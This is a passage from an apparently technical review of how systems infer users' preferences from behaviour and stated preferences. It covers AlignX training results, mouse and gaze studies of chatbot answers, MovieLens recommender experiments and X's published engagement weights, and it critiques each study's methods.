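2. It estimates her stances from each choice. She first picks a long, detailed answer over a short, vague one, which suggests +1 on both dimensions. She then picks a short, detailed answer over a long, vague one, which suggests +1 on detail and −1 on length. Finally, she picks the shorter of two equally detailed answers, which suggests 0 and −1.
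3. It combines the estimates. The averages are 0.67 for detail and −0.33 for length.

The first choice could not show whether she wanted detail or length, but the other two help separate them. The system can now score a new answer directly, and she can correct the profile if it is wrong. However, the profile can only contain the dimensions that someone chose in the first step.

Li, Guan and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches in *From 1,000,000 Users to Every User*. Three of them also wrote the survey by Guan and colleagues. Their dataset, AlignX, has 1.3 million examples and 90 preference dimensions drawn from psychological theories of personality and needs, earlier alignment research and social media interest tags. The stance on each dimension can only be positive, negative or neutral.

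About 93% of the examples come from Reddit, where many people reply to the same post. Li and colleagues built them as follows:

1. A language model rated how strongly each reply showed each quality.
2. The researchers grouped similar replies, took two from different groups and designated one as the preferred reply. If it showed more of a quality than the other reply, the user's stance on that quality was positive. If it showed less, the stance was negative, and if the two were equal, it was neutral.
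3. They searched the dataset for 16 other replies that resembled the preferred one, and for 16 pairs of replies that resembled the target pair. These became the user's writing and past choices.
4. They worked out the stances in this history. In the user's writing, a rating above the midpoint counted as positive and one below it as negative. In the past choices, they compared the two replies as before. A majority vote over the 16 items then decided the stance on each quality.
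5. A language model compared the two target replies and wrote a description of a person who would prefer the designated one.

The "users" are therefore composites. No Reddit user made the choices, and the 16 replies may come from different people. A majority vote of nine to seven also gives the same stance as a unanimous one, so the stance doesn't show how consistent a history is.

### Training with and without a profile

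Li and colleagues trained two versions of a language model on these examples. The end-to-end version, called in-context alignment, has the raw history in its prompt. In the other version, called preference-bridged alignment, a separate language model labels the stances in each item of the history. The system averages the labels, rounds each average to positive, negative or neutral, and puts a short description of the non-neutral stances in the prompt instead of the history.

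The training rule is the same for both. Let m be the log of the probability that the model gives the preferred reply minus the log of the probability that it gives the other one. Let m₀ be the same difference for a fixed reference model with the same prompt. Training minimises

−log σ(β(m − m₀))

where σ is the function from the Bradley–Terry model and β controls how closely the model stays to the reference. The loss falls as m rises above m₀, so the model learns to favour the preferred reply more than the reference does. In the tests, Llama 3.1 8B was the reference, and a case counted as correct if m was greater than m₀. The table gives accuracy on AlignX's own test set.

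| Information about the user | In-context | Preference-bridged |
|---|---|---|
| 16 replies | 59.6% | 57.8% |
| 16 choices | 58.5% | 59.7% |
| Written description | 91.4% | 88.5% |
| All three | 75.2% | 71.1% |
| True stances, replacing the inferred ones | – | 91.4% |

Both versions did far better with a description than with behaviour. Li and colleagues classify the description as demographic information, but it mostly states what the user likes, such as direct communication, so it is close to an explicit preference. When they gave the preference-bridged model the true stances, its accuracy with all three kinds of information rose from 71.1% to 91.4%. They conclude that the main difficulty is inferring the preferences, since the model used them well once it had them.

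The size of the gap is misleading, though, because the true stances and the description both come from comparing the two target replies. A real user who says she likes detail has not seen either reply, and her statement would leave out many qualities on which they differ. The 91% is therefore closer to a ceiling than to an estimate of how well a model would do with ordinary stated preferences.

Neither version was better overall. On P-SOUPS, a test in which users can want more or less expertise, information or friendliness of style, the preference-bridged model scored 81.7% and the in-context model 63.3%. On PRISM, which has no defined dimensions, the in-context model scored 68.2% and the preference-bridged model 55.9%. When Li and colleagues increased the training data from about 92,000 examples to the full 1.3 million, the preference-bridged model improved on both tests and the in-context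 model got worse. They suspect that the in-context model had fitted patterns specific to AlignX. But on AlignX's own test set, GPT-4, acting as judge, chose the in-context model's full written response in 58% of cases.

Li and colleagues ran three further tests on the models trained with 92,000 examples:

- **Few interactions.** With only two items of history, accuracy was about 54%. With 16 choices, the preference-bridged model reached about 59%.
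- **New dimensions.** The researchers trained the models further on 6,355 examples about humour and practicality, which were not among the 90 dimensions. The in-context model then scored 53.6% and the preference-bridged model 53.7%, compared with 51.8% for Llama 3.1 8B after the same extra training. Li and colleagues call this strong adaptation, but the gain is under two points, and all three scores are close to the 50% expected from guessing.
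- **Reversed preferences.** The researchers swapped the preferred and rejected replies in both the history and the target. On AlignX, the preference-bridged model changed its ranking to match in 51% of cases and the in-context model in 37%. On P-SOUPS, both managed about 60%. Models without the special training managed only 3% to 15% across the two tests.

A model could score well by learning what most people like, so the reversal test is a useful check on whether it uses the history. A model that relied entirely on the history, and interpreted it correctly, would change its ranking every time the history was reversed. The trained models clearly use the history, but on AlignX they keep the same ranking about half the time or more after a reversal.

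Li and colleagues kept an example in AlignX only if the history and the target reply agreed on at least one quality. The two can still disagree on other qualities, and single items in the history can go against the majority. But a real user's history may not apply to the current request at all. The biologist might want detail at work and a brief answer about a trip to Japan, and if her work history conflicted with the target on every quality that mattered, the example would be left out. A model trained on AlignX therefore gets no practice in recognising when a history doesn't apply, and the test set doesn't penalise it for failing to do so. Real users would probably be harder to predict, and even on these selected examples, accuracy from behaviour alone was below 60%.

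PrefEval does include conflicting preferences. When Zhao and colleagues had the user state two contradictory preferences in one conversation, models followed the later one more often than when it was stated alone. The researchers think repeated mentions draw the model's attention to preferences in general. But in this test the later preference replaced the earlier one, whereas the biologist would hold both of her preferences at once.

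### Can a capable model simply read the history?

A modern language model can summarise a long conversation and say what the speaker seems to want, without any training on preference data. If it can do the same with a user's history, a developer may not need AlignX or anything like it.

AlignX's results are compatible with this, even though three ordinary models with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored only between 47% and 52% on its test set. The accuracy measure compares each model with Llama 3.1 8B given the same history. If two models use a history equally well, neither will favour the preferred reply more than the other does, and the score will be around 50%. So these scores show only that the three models did no better than the reference, which may itself have benefited from the history. All of these models are also small and date from 2024 or earlier.

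*Inferring the Unspoken* by Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tests newer models on planning for household robots in a simulator. The model is given three records of how a person did various chores, then a vague instruction, such as "Prepare an apple", in a new room. It must plan the steps to suit that person, for example by washing fruit before serving it. Xu and colleagues compared three conditions, in which the model planned directly from the records, wrote down the preference it had inferred and then planned, or received the true preference. The table gives the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the model's plan into the correct one, so lower is better.

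| Type of preference | Condition | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handling and placing objects | Straight from records | 6.07 | 6.72 | 8.72 |
| | Inferred preference first | 2.41 | 2.56 | 4.28 |
| | True preference | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Order of tasks | Straight from records | 21.92 | 21.47 | 24.51 |
| | Inferred preference first | 12.48 | 13.84 | 12.57 |
| | True preference | 9.77 | 9.17 | 10.24 |

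GPT-5.5 and Claude read logs of the actions, and Gemini watched video. None had special training for the task, yet writing down the preference first cut their errors by a third to two thirds. Part of this reduction may come from telling the models to look for a preference, because the prompt for planning straight from the records didn't mention one. PrefEval's reminder had a similar effect.

For handling and placing objects, the models made almost no errors when given the true preference, so nearly all their errors without it came from inferring it wrongly. Xu and colleagues draw this conclusion about the whole benchmark, but it fits task ordering less well. GPT-5.5 still made 9.77 ordering errors with the true preference, compared with 12.48 with the inferred one, so most of its ordering errors came from planning.

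A small experiment in RealPref suggests that writing preferences down also helps in chat. Guo and colleagues gave Qwen3 235B the five past exchanges most similar to the question. Its awareness score was 4.45 out of 5 when users had stated their preferences directly, but 3.70 when they had hinted at them over several sessions. With notes from Mem0, a memory system that extracts and stores information from conversations, the scores were 4.48 and 4.29. The notes removed about three quarters of the gap between stated and implied preferences. But GPT-5 mini processed the conversations for Mem0, so the improvement may partly come from a second model's interpretation of the hints.

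Further training can still help a model that interprets hints well but doesn't act on them. Zhao and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on most of PrefEval's topics and tested it on the rest. Without a reminder, the trained model followed preferences better than the original model did with any of their prompting or retrieval methods. Mistral 7B had written the training answers itself when given a reminder, so the training taught it to do by default what it could already do on request, and added no new information about what users' hints mean.

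### What pretraining supplies

Models learn most of what hints mean during pretraining, when developers train them to predict large amounts of text. In an example from *Know It, Act on It* (2026), a user describes sneezing and watery eyes on windy days when there is blossom, and asks for tablets that won't make them sleepy, but never mentions an allergy. A model can infer the allergy because many people have written about hay fever in similar terms, and it can then avoid recommending a picnic in a meadow.

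This is a learned mapping in Guan and colleagues' sense, since it comes from data and turns an indirect signal into something the system can use. But the data are other people's writing, so the developer doesn't have to collect histories or preference labels to fit it. The same mapping serves every user, much like the scorers that supply ratings for direct scoring. Guan and colleagues are therefore right that implicit preferences "require data-driven learning", but this doesn't mean each personalised system needs its own training stage.

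Pretraining helps most when a signal has a usual meaning. It would mislead a model about a user who types "ok" after answers she likes and "thanks" after the others, and it provides little evidence of why somebody copied a paragraph. In such cases the model must infer the user's habits from examples in the prompt. This is still learning from data, although the model's parameters don't change. *APM* (2026), a test of adapting style to a user's conversation history, isolates this kind of learning by making the link between signals and preferences arbitrary, so a model can beat the baseline only by inferring the link from that history.

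Language models wrote most of the hints in PrefEval and RealPref after being told which preference to convey. A model told to hint at a dislike of the gym, for example, probably does so in the most typical way, which is also the easiest for another language model to recognise. Real users' hints are likely to be less clear, and some users will give none.

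## Studies that record behaviour and judgement from the same people

Researchers already know which preference a hint should convey when a language model writes it, but they have to ask a real person what lingering on a page meant. Several studies have therefore recorded what people did with articles, music or chatbot answers and also asked them to judge the same items.

### Reading, clicking and listening

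By the early 2000s, researchers had often found that people keep useful documents open for longer, but most of their studies covered a single activity, such as reading the news. Kelly and Belkin (2004), in *Display Time as Implicit Feedback*, tested this on everything that seven PhD students did online during a 14-week semester. They gave each student a laptop that logged how long every web page stayed in the active browser window. Once a week, the students assigned a selection of the pages they had visited to tasks such as "dissertation" or "shopping", and rated each page's usefulness for its task from 1 to 7. They rated 4,845 pages in all. The logging software often failed, so the analysis used only the 58% of display times that came from the laptops.

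Display time had a statistically significant relationship with usefulness for only one of the seven students, and even then the only clear differences were between pages rated 1 and pages rated 6 or 7. The task mattered more. Display times differed significantly between tasks for five students, one of whom spent longer on news pages than on shopping pages. Personal habits also mattered, since one student consistently kept pages open for longer than the others did, and another for less time. A long display time could therefore reflect the page's usefulness, the task or the student's habits.

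Kelly and Belkin don't claim that seven students represent anyone else. The study could also have missed a weak relationship, because the students rated pages up to a week after reading them and there may have been few useless pages to compare with the useful ones (average ratings ranged from 4.6 to 6.1). A more basic problem was that the display times had almost no correlation (0.013 across the 2,776 pages with both measurements) with those from a second log, kept on a server that the pages passed through. A developer with only the server log would have had times almost unrelated to how long each page was in front of the reader.

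White and Kelly (2006) then tested rules that count a page as relevant if it is displayed for longer than a threshold, which they varied with the context. According to *Personalizing Information Retrieval Using Task Features*, setting the threshold by task made the feedback more useful to a search system. The rule is simple, but choosing the threshold requires some evidence about how long people spend on each kind of task.

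Clicks have a different weakness, because people click on an article before they read it. In the laboratory study *Between Clicks and Satisfaction*, Lu and colleagues (2018) distinguished mobile news readers' preferences before opening an article, after reading it and at the end of the session. These preferences changed often, partly because of the quality of the articles, and clicks did not match them well. The researchers built a model that predicted whether a reader had liked a clicked article from reading speed, the time the article spent on screen, and information about its quality and context. Replacing clicks with these predictions significantly improved their estimates of readers' satisfaction with a whole list of articles.

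The 15% figure for clicks on strongly disliked articles, which Maghakian and colleagues take from this study, could mean two things. If 15% of all clicks went to such articles, a click is still fairly good evidence that the reader did not strongly dislike the article. If readers clicked on 15% of the articles they strongly disliked, the share of misleading clicks depends on how many of those articles they saw. Suppose a reader sees 60 strongly disliked articles and 40 liked ones, and clicks on 15% of the first group and half of the second. Then 9 of the 29 clicks, or 31%, are misleading.

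In a later study by the same group, *Quality Effects on User Preferences and Behaviors in Mobile News Streaming* (2019), the researchers asked people which topics interested them, then had them read lists of articles that varied in quality. People liked the low-quality articles less. Someone interested in football, for example, won't necessarily enjoy a badly written match report, so a system that scored articles only on stated topics would miss part of what readers cared about.

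Parra, Karatzoglou and colleagues (2011) fitted a mapping directly from music listening behaviour to ratings in *Implicit Feedback Recommendation via Implicit-to-Explicit Ordinal Logistic Regression Mapping*. Ordinal logistic regression first combines the signals, such as the number of plays, into a single score s. It then estimates the probability that the rating is k stars or lower as σ(θₖ − s), where σ is the function from the Bradley–Terry model and the θs are cut-off points learned from the data. Suppose the cut-offs for three and four stars are 0.5 and 2, and an album has a score of 1. The probability of four stars or fewer is σ(1) = 0.73, and the probability of three or fewer is σ(−0.5) = 0.38. The album therefore has a 35% chance of four stars and a 27% chance of five. The cut-offs don't have to be evenly spaced, so going from four stars to five can take many more plays than going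 from three to four.

*Walk the Talk* (2011), a related user study by Parra and Amatriain, had found a strong relationship between listening and ratings, with ratings also depending on how recently people had listened. Guan and colleagues mean this kind of mapping from listening to ratings when they say that implicit preferences require learning. Fitting the mapping requires ratings from at least some listeners. It can then estimate a person's rating for an album they have played but not rated. Predicting their rating for an album they have never played requires a second model, because there are no plays to map.

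### Mouse and gaze on chatbot answers

Chatbot answers usually contain little to click on. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that only 1–3% of users rate answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and earlier evidence that asking more often can annoy people. They therefore studied mouse and eye movements, which users produce without trying. (This is a different group from the Chang and colleagues who tested how well models rewrite texts.)

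The researchers recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and kept the data from 59 of them. Each worker chose topics from a list of fairly well-known Wikipedia subjects, asked at least three questions about each topic and spent at least 90 seconds on the conversation. The answers came from GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 70B and versions of Claude Sonnet. About ten times a second, the website recorded the position of the mouse pointer and used the worker's webcam to estimate where they were looking.

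The resulting dataset, IFLLM, has 1,336 entries, which Chang and colleagues call tasks in some places and questions in others. In 641 of them, the worker saw one answer at a time, rated it from 1 to 5 and compared it with the previous one. In the other 695, the worker saw two answers side by side and had to choose between them before asking the next question.

Chang and colleagues turned each recording into features such as the time spent on each answer and the furthest point the worker reached in it. They then trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to predict the worker's choice from these features. Each tree checks a series of conditions, such as whether the worker read further in the left answer than in the right one. To test the model, they divided the 695 comparisons into five parts, trained on four and predicted the fifth, and repeated this until they had predicted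 every part.

| Information used | Model | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the question and answers | Claude Sonnet 4.6, without training | 53.0% |
| Text of the question and answers | ModernBERT, a small language model, after training | 55.5% |
| Text lengths, mouse and gaze, all features | Random forest | 60.7% |
| Selected features without mouse | Random forest | 60.9% |
| Selected features without gaze | Random forest | 62.7% |
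| Selected features with mouse and gaze | Random forest | 64.2% |

Predicting workers' choices from the text alone was barely better than guessing. Chang and colleagues think this is because capable chatbots rarely make errors that a newcomer to the topic would notice. Workers tended to prefer the answer they had read further into and spent more time on, though the effect levelled off once they had read most of an answer.

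The mouse was more useful than the webcam partly because of the page layout. Long answers did not fit in their boxes, so workers had to move the pointer over an answer to scroll through it. For short answers, the pointer followed the eyes only loosely, and the forest relied much more on gaze. Phones have no pointer, so the same mapping wouldn't work on them.

The 64.2% is probably too high. Chang and colleagues chose the 50 most useful features by looking at all 695 comparisons, including those they later used for testing, so a feature that matched some of the test choices by luck was more likely to be chosen. The forest with all the features avoids this problem and got 60.7%. Choosing features from the training parts alone might have done somewhat better than that, so the true advantage over text is probably between five and nine percentage points.

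Comparing two answers also avoids much of the problem Kelly and Belkin had. A slow reader is slow on both answers, and both belong to the same task, so the difference in reading time is easier to interpret than the time itself. When workers compared an answer with the previous one, the forest still got 62.9% right, against 52.4% for text, although this test had only 248 cases. But when Chang and colleagues tried to predict the score from 1 to 5 that a worker gave a single answer, R² was only about 0.05. They suggest that workers used the scale differently, and note that the same worker rarely changed their score within a session. Ordinary chatbot users mostly see one answer at a time, so the single-answer result may be closer to everyday use. The workers also knew they would have to give a verdict, which may have made them read more carefully than they normally would.

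A signal that is right only 64% of the time can still be useful if there is enough of it. If the errors are random, labels with accuracy a shrink the average preference in the data to 2a − 1 times its true size, so a developer needs about 1/(2a − 1)² times as many labels for the same precision. That is about 12 times as many at 64.2% accuracy and 22 times as many at 60.7%. If only 1–3% of users give explicit feedback, behaviour is available from 33 to 100 times as many people. On this rough calculation, the extra data could make up for the errors when training pools many users. When a system learns one person's preferences, however, that person has to supply all the data. PReF learned a new user's weights from about 20 choices, so it might need around 250 choices inferred from mouse and gaze to do as well.

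Chang and colleagues fitted one mapping for all the workers and did not test personalisation. Adding an input to the forest that identified which of the five most active workers had made a choice did not help. This suggests that a worker who reads further into an answer usually likes it more, but it does not show whether a system could learn that a particular worker reads bad answers to the end to find the mistakes.

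### Training on inferred choices

Chang and colleagues then tested whether labels inferred from behaviour could improve language models. They used eight small models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, some of them quite old, such as GPT-2 XL. They first trained each model to imitate all the chatbots' answers, then to make the preferred answer in each pair more probable than the other. The random forest or the text-based model predicted which answer was preferred, except in a further run that used the worker's actual choice.

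GPT-4.1 mini compared the answers each model gave to 300 new questions before and after the preference training, and scored each answer from 1 to 10. The table gives the average gain across all eight models, with a standard error of about 0.05 in each row.

| Source of the labels | Agreement with workers' choices | Gain in judged quality |
|---|---|---|
| Workers' own choices | 100% by definition | 0.11 |
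| Text | 55.5% | 0.12 |
| Selected features without mouse | 60.9% | 0.11 |
| Selected features without gaze | 62.7% | 0.35 |
| Selected features with mouse and gaze | 64.2% | 0.19 |

The mouse-based labels gave nearly three times the gain of the text-based ones. Longer answers don't explain the difference, because the answers became about 11% shorter. But more accurate labels didn't consistently give larger gains. The most accurate predictions gave little more than half the gain of the second most accurate, and no labels gave a smaller gain than the workers' own choices, which all the other labels were meant to predict. Chang and colleagues suspect that the models trained with gaze data had picked up noise from the webcams.

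A difference in training loss alone could explain Chang and colleagues' result, so it doesn't show that watching people works better than asking them. For the predicted labels, they used a loss that gives more weight to confident predictions. For the workers' choices, which came without a measure of confidence, they used the standard loss. If the workers had also said how sure they were, their choices might have done just as well.

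The judge is another problem, because GPT-4.1 mini scored general quality and had no information about what the workers liked. Suppose a worker prefers chatty answers and the judge scores concise ones higher. A personalised system should learn the worker's taste, but training on the worker's real choices would lower the score, while a less accurate prediction that missed this taste might raise it.

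Chang and colleagues checked the judge against people on only 30 questions and one model, Llama 3.2 3B, using labels based on mouse and gaze together. They did not check the mouse-only labels, which had the largest gain. Two workers scored each answer, and on average they gave the model 0.38 points more after training on the behaviour-based labels. For the text-based labels, the paper reports a loss of 0.05 in one table and 0.41 in another. The two workers often disagreed, with rank correlations of 0.25 and 0.35 between their overall scores. On the full set of 300 questions, GPT-4.1 mini, unlike the workers, scored the text-trained version of Llama higher, with a gain of 0.54 compared with 0.38 for the behaviour-trained version.

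Chang and colleagues point out a more fundamental limitation, which is that their reward model takes the user's behaviour as an input, so **it cannot score a response until somebody has read it**. An ordinary reward model can score thousands of new responses during training without anyone seeing them, but with this one a developer would have to show users the responses from every round of training and record their reactions. They avoided this by training only on answers that the workers had already seen.

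The reward model therefore estimates a verdict the user did not give, much as Parra and colleagues' regression estimates a missing star rating. Scoring an unseen response takes a second learned mapping, from its text to the estimated verdict. Direct scoring needs no reaction from the user, a contrast Guan and colleagues draw. GPT-4.1 mini rated the trained models' answers to new questions as better, so the second mapping can work for users in general.

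### How consistent people's own judgements are

All of these studies use the person's own verdict as the correct answer, but people don't always give the same verdict twice. In *I Like It... I Like It Not*, Amatriain, Pujol and Oliver (2009) asked 118 people to rate the same 100 films on three occasions. The root mean squared error between two sets of ratings was between 0.56 and 0.82 stars, depending on the comparison. An error of 0.56 would result if 31% of the ratings moved by one star and the rest stayed the same.

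This limits how accurate any method can be. If both ratings vary equally around a stable opinion, a system that knew the opinion exactly would still miss a single rating by about 0.4 to 0.6 stars. Choices have a similar limit. If someone would make the same choice again 80% of the time, each choice matches their usual preference about 89% of the time (0.89² + 0.11² ≈ 0.8), so no method could predict more than about 89% of their choices. The limit for the IFLLM workers is unknown because they made each choice only once. If they often had no real preference between two good answers, 64% might be closer to the maximum than it looks.

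Film ratings, though, are explicit feedback, whereas direct scoring needs explicit preferences. Market researchers have compared stated preferences with inferred ones for decades. In conjoint analysis, people rate or choose between products described by their attributes, such as price and size, and the researcher infers from the answers how much each attribute matters. PReF estimates a user's weights in much the same way, except that its attributes are unnamed. In the self-explicated approach, people instead say how much they like each level of an attribute and how important the attribute is. The researcher multiplies the two values for each attribute and adds up the results, which is a form of direct scoring.

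Srinivasan and Park (1997), in *Surprising Robustness of the Self-Explicated Approach to Customer Preference Structure Measurement*, found that MBA students' stated weights alone predicted their job choices at least as well as a method that combined those weights with a conjoint exercise. Yet Slovic and Lichtenstein (1971), reviewing research on human judgement, concluded that people misjudge their own weights, overestimating the influence of minor considerations and underestimating how far they rely on a few major ones.

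Both findings can be true because moderate errors in the weights often leave the ranking unchanged. Suppose a student's stated weights for salary, location and hours are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, but her choices imply 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. One job scores 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4 on these attributes, and another scores 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5. The first job ranks higher either way, by 0.63 to 0.53 with her stated weights and by 0.72 to 0.52 with the implied ones. The errors matter when the options are close, as with the long and short answers in the earlier example of direct scoring.

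This success may not carry over to chatbot answers. An MBA student has probably thought a lot about salary and location, and an employer can state the salary. Few people have thought about how formal they want an explanation to be, and two people may mean different things by "formal".

### Stated preferences and choices in PRISM

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) report the closest test with real chatbot users in *Drift*. They gave GPT-4 Turbo the self-introductions of PRISM participants and their stated wishes for language models, then asked it to predict which responses each participant had preferred. It was right about 57% of the time. The researchers suggest that stated preferences may be too incomplete to explain people's choices, or may not match them, and they cite work in psychology on how hard people find it to put their preferences into words. They also say that their analysis was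 not comprehensive.

The PRISM participants' statements were general, unlike the true stances in AlignX, which came from the target replies themselves. This may explain the poor result of 57% for explicit preferences. One participant reported using language models for research, creative writing, relationship advice and several other things. She later asked about the American Civil War, as a topic that had caused much disagreement. She preferred a response that offered to clarify people's differences of opinion over one that stressed that a language model has no opinions. This preference would have been hard to predict from her list of uses.

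GPT-4 Turbo also wasn't scoring preferences directly, since the participants had not supplied a preference vector. The model had to infer which statements were relevant and what they implied, so a wrong prediction might come from the statements or from the model, which is now old.

The figure also lacks a baseline, because Kim and colleagues don't report how well GPT-4 Turbo did without the participants' statements. If it would have got 57% anyway by picking the better response, the statements added nothing. The IFLLM comparisons are different, but on them Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemma 4 31B got 53% and 55% with no information about the worker. Kim and colleagues don't report how many choices they tested either. The margin of error would be about ten points either way with 100 choices, which would make 57% indistinguishable from guessing, but only about one point with 10,000.

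Drift itself infers preferences from past choices, and unlike PReF it uses qualities with names. It has a list of about 40, including "concise", "formal" and "humorous", and needs no trained scorer for any of them. To rate a response for concision, it measures how much more probable a small language model finds the response when the prompt asks for a concise assistant instead of an ordinary one. It then averages these ratings over the responses a user chose and over those they rejected, and takes the difference. If the chosen responses score 0.6 higher on concision and 0.8 lower on formality, the user's weights are 0.6 and −0.8. (Drift scales the weights so that their squares add up to one, which these already do.)

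This is a very simple form of preference inference, since all it learns about the user is an average of their own choices. For a participant who said they used language models only to learn languages, the largest difference was in favour of concision, while old-fashioned English, exclamations and proverbs counted against a response. Kim and colleagues find this plausible for a language learner, but the participant had not stated a view on any of those qualities, so the plausibility doesn't confirm that the inferred vector is accurate.

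Kim and colleagues report an accuracy of about 70% for one PRISM participant after 50 choices. The comparison with 57% is weak. The researchers selected this participant and five others because they had made unusually many choices, but even these six had made only a little over 50 each, so few choices can have been left for testing. The 57% may also come from a different and larger group.

Drift's results also suggest why a short statement of preferences might miss a lot. Kim and colleagues cut the list of qualities from 40 to 10 and then to 5, keeping those with the largest weights. Accuracy fell only modestly for simulated users, but slightly more for the PRISM participants. The researchers take this to mean that real people's preferences are more complex. A version with five qualities from HelpSteer2, a successor to HelpSteer, did worse than the full list, even though the scorers for those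 five came from human ratings made for the purpose. If real preferences depend on many qualities that each matter a little, a user who states two or three has described only part of what will decide their next choice.

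## Deployed systems that learn from user behaviour

A company that runs a live service can log far more behaviour than any of these studies recorded. It can also evaluate a change with an A/B test, which randomly assigns each user to one of two versions of the service. But without a separate record of satisfaction, the test shows only which version produced more of the logged behaviour.

### Ratings and actions on MovieLens

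In *Explicit or Implicit Feedback?*, Zhao, Harper and colleagues (2018; not the Zhao and colleagues who introduced PrefEval) asked what had changed when the industry moved from ratings to behaviour. Netflix had once backed a contest to predict star ratings, but its engineers later argued that ranking films by predicted rating can leave out films that people want to watch but wouldn't rate highly. The researchers used MovieLens, a film information site whose users, unusually, mostly go there to rate films. This let them train recommenders on either ratings or behaviour, try them on real users and ask those users what they thought.

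The two main recommenders used the same formula to score film i for user u:

score = b₀ + bᵤ + bᵢ + Uᵤ · Vᵢ

Here b₀ is a baseline, bᵤ and bᵢ are adjustments for the user and the film, and the last term is the dot product of 30 numbers for the user and 30 for the film. The rating-based recommender learned these numbers by fitting the score to past star ratings. The action-based one used σ to turn the score into the probability that the user would take a positive action when the site displayed the film.

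For every user, the researchers counted the same actions as positive, which were opening a film's details, adding it to a wishlist, or giving it at least four stars. The system learned which films would lead each user to take these actions, not what the actions meant. The implicit signal was partly explicit because it included high ratings.

Zhao and colleagues randomly assigned 1,508 users to these two recommenders and four others, about 250 to each, and followed each user for a month in 2017. In the table, a negative action is a rating of 3.5 stars or lower or a click on "not interested".

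| | Rating-based | Action-based |
|---|---|---|
| Front-page views per user | 9.6 | 13.1 |
| Views of further pages of films per user | 41.8 | 72.6 |
| Front-page views with a positive action | 7.4% | 14.7% |
| Front-page views with a negative action | 2.0% | 5.2% |
| Further pages with a negative action | 17.5% | 33.0% |
| Average answer on overall satisfaction | 2.89 | 3.03 |

Every difference except the one in satisfaction was statistically significant. The action-based recommender doubled the rate of positive actions on the front page, as expected from its training, but negative actions rose by an even larger factor. The rating-based recommender had 3.7 front-page views with a positive action for every one with a negative action, and the action-based recommender had 2.8. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the action-based recommender was less precise.

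That conclusion depends on what a low rating means. People mostly rate films they have already seen, so a recommender that shows them more of those films will collect more ratings, both high and low, whether or not its suggestions are better. A rating of 3.5 stars out of five also shows little dissatisfaction. Clicks on "not interested" are clearer evidence, but the published rates combine them with low ratings.

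The 74% increase in further pages is also ambiguous. A company that counted page views would probably have reported it as a success, but on MovieLens, people who viewed more of these pages tended to be less satisfied, perhaps because they kept looking when they couldn't find anything to watch. This correlation doesn't prove that the extra browsing made anyone unhappy.

The survey was too small to show whether training on actions lowered satisfaction. Each question had only about 60 answers per recommender. If answers varied by about one point around their average, two recommenders would have had to differ by nearly 0.4 points for the difference to be significant, even before the researchers corrected for making many comparisons. The site invited people to answer while they were browsing the further pages, so the survey would have missed users who never went there. The experiment still shows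 that positive actions can double without a detectable improvement in what users say about the recommendations.

One of the other recommenders combined the predicted rating with the predicted action and adjusted the weight on each as users responded. Its rate of positive actions, 13.3% of front-page views, was nearly as high as the action-based recommender's. Users viewed 48.4 further pages each on average, not significantly more than with ratings alone. Negative actions stayed high, at 4.9%.

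Another recommender was designed to maximise the chance that a user would return within a week, which seems a better measure of satisfaction than a click. But users did not return significantly more often. Their average satisfaction, 2.62, was the lowest of the six groups, though not significantly lower than with the rating-based recommender. People return to a film site for many reasons besides the films it last recommended. Zhao and colleagues think such a system would need to know more about the circumstances of each visit, and that their simple linear model may not have been powerful enough.

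### A feed formula with published weights

In MovieLens, every positive action counted the same. A social media feed combines many more kinds of action, and its developers must decide how much weight to give each. Twitter, now X, published its formula for combining them in 2023. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, no major platform had done so before. For each post, machine-learned models predict the probability that the user will take each of several actions. The system multiplies each probability by a weight, adds the results, and places posts with higher totals higher in the feed.

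In *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics reports how Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist, interpreted Twitter's 2023 weights. In his reading, a like was worth half a retweet, a reply was worth 27 retweets, and a reply that the post's author responded to was worth 75 retweets.

To see how much depends on such numbers, suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking one post, a 1% chance of retweeting it and a 0.2% chance of replying. For a second post, the chances are 2%, 0.5% and 1%. With a retweet worth 1, the totals are

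- first post: 0.5 × 0.10 + 1 × 0.01 + 27 × 0.002 = 0.114
- second post: 0.5 × 0.02 + 1 × 0.005 + 27 × 0.01 = 0.285

The second post ranks much higher, although the user is five times as likely to like the first. If a reply were worth 5 retweets instead of 27, the first post would score higher, at 0.070 to 0.065. People reply to argue as well as to thank an author, and the formula adds the same amount for both.

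X published a new version of its recommendation system in January 2026. According to Social Media Today's *X Publishes AI-Powered Algorithm Code*, the part that finds posts from accounts the user doesn't follow bases its predictions on the last 128 posts the user engaged with. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times more than a like"), reports that on 13 August X added the weights it uses in production. Another reading of the code, *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, counts about sixty predictions for each post. These include whether the user will reply, follow the author or watch the video, how many seconds they will spend looking at the post, and whether they will take unwelcome actions such as muting, blocking or reporting. If both readings are right, a like has a weight of 0.5 and copying a link has a weight of 20.

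X claims in its description of the code to have "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". It also says that the final score is a weighted combination of predicted engagements. Learning has therefore replaced many of the old rules for predicting what users will do, but a separate set of weights still determines how much each action counts.

A written rule can supply this part of the mapping, as it did for the website visits in Breese and colleagues' study, because a company can decide that a copied link is worth 40 likes. The resulting sum resembles direct scoring, except that X sets the weights instead of the user and applies them to actions, not to qualities of the post. For example, the sum has no term for technical detail, even if a user wants more technical posts.

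### What evidence could support the weights

X may give a copied link 40 times the weight of a like because copying is rarer, and not because X considers it 40 times better as evidence of liking. If users like 4% of the posts they see and copy links to 0.1%, the two actions add the same amount to the average post's score (0.5 × 0.04 = 20 × 0.001 = 0.02). Without a large weight, a rare action would hardly affect the ranking. This may justify a large weight, but it doesn't justify any particular number.

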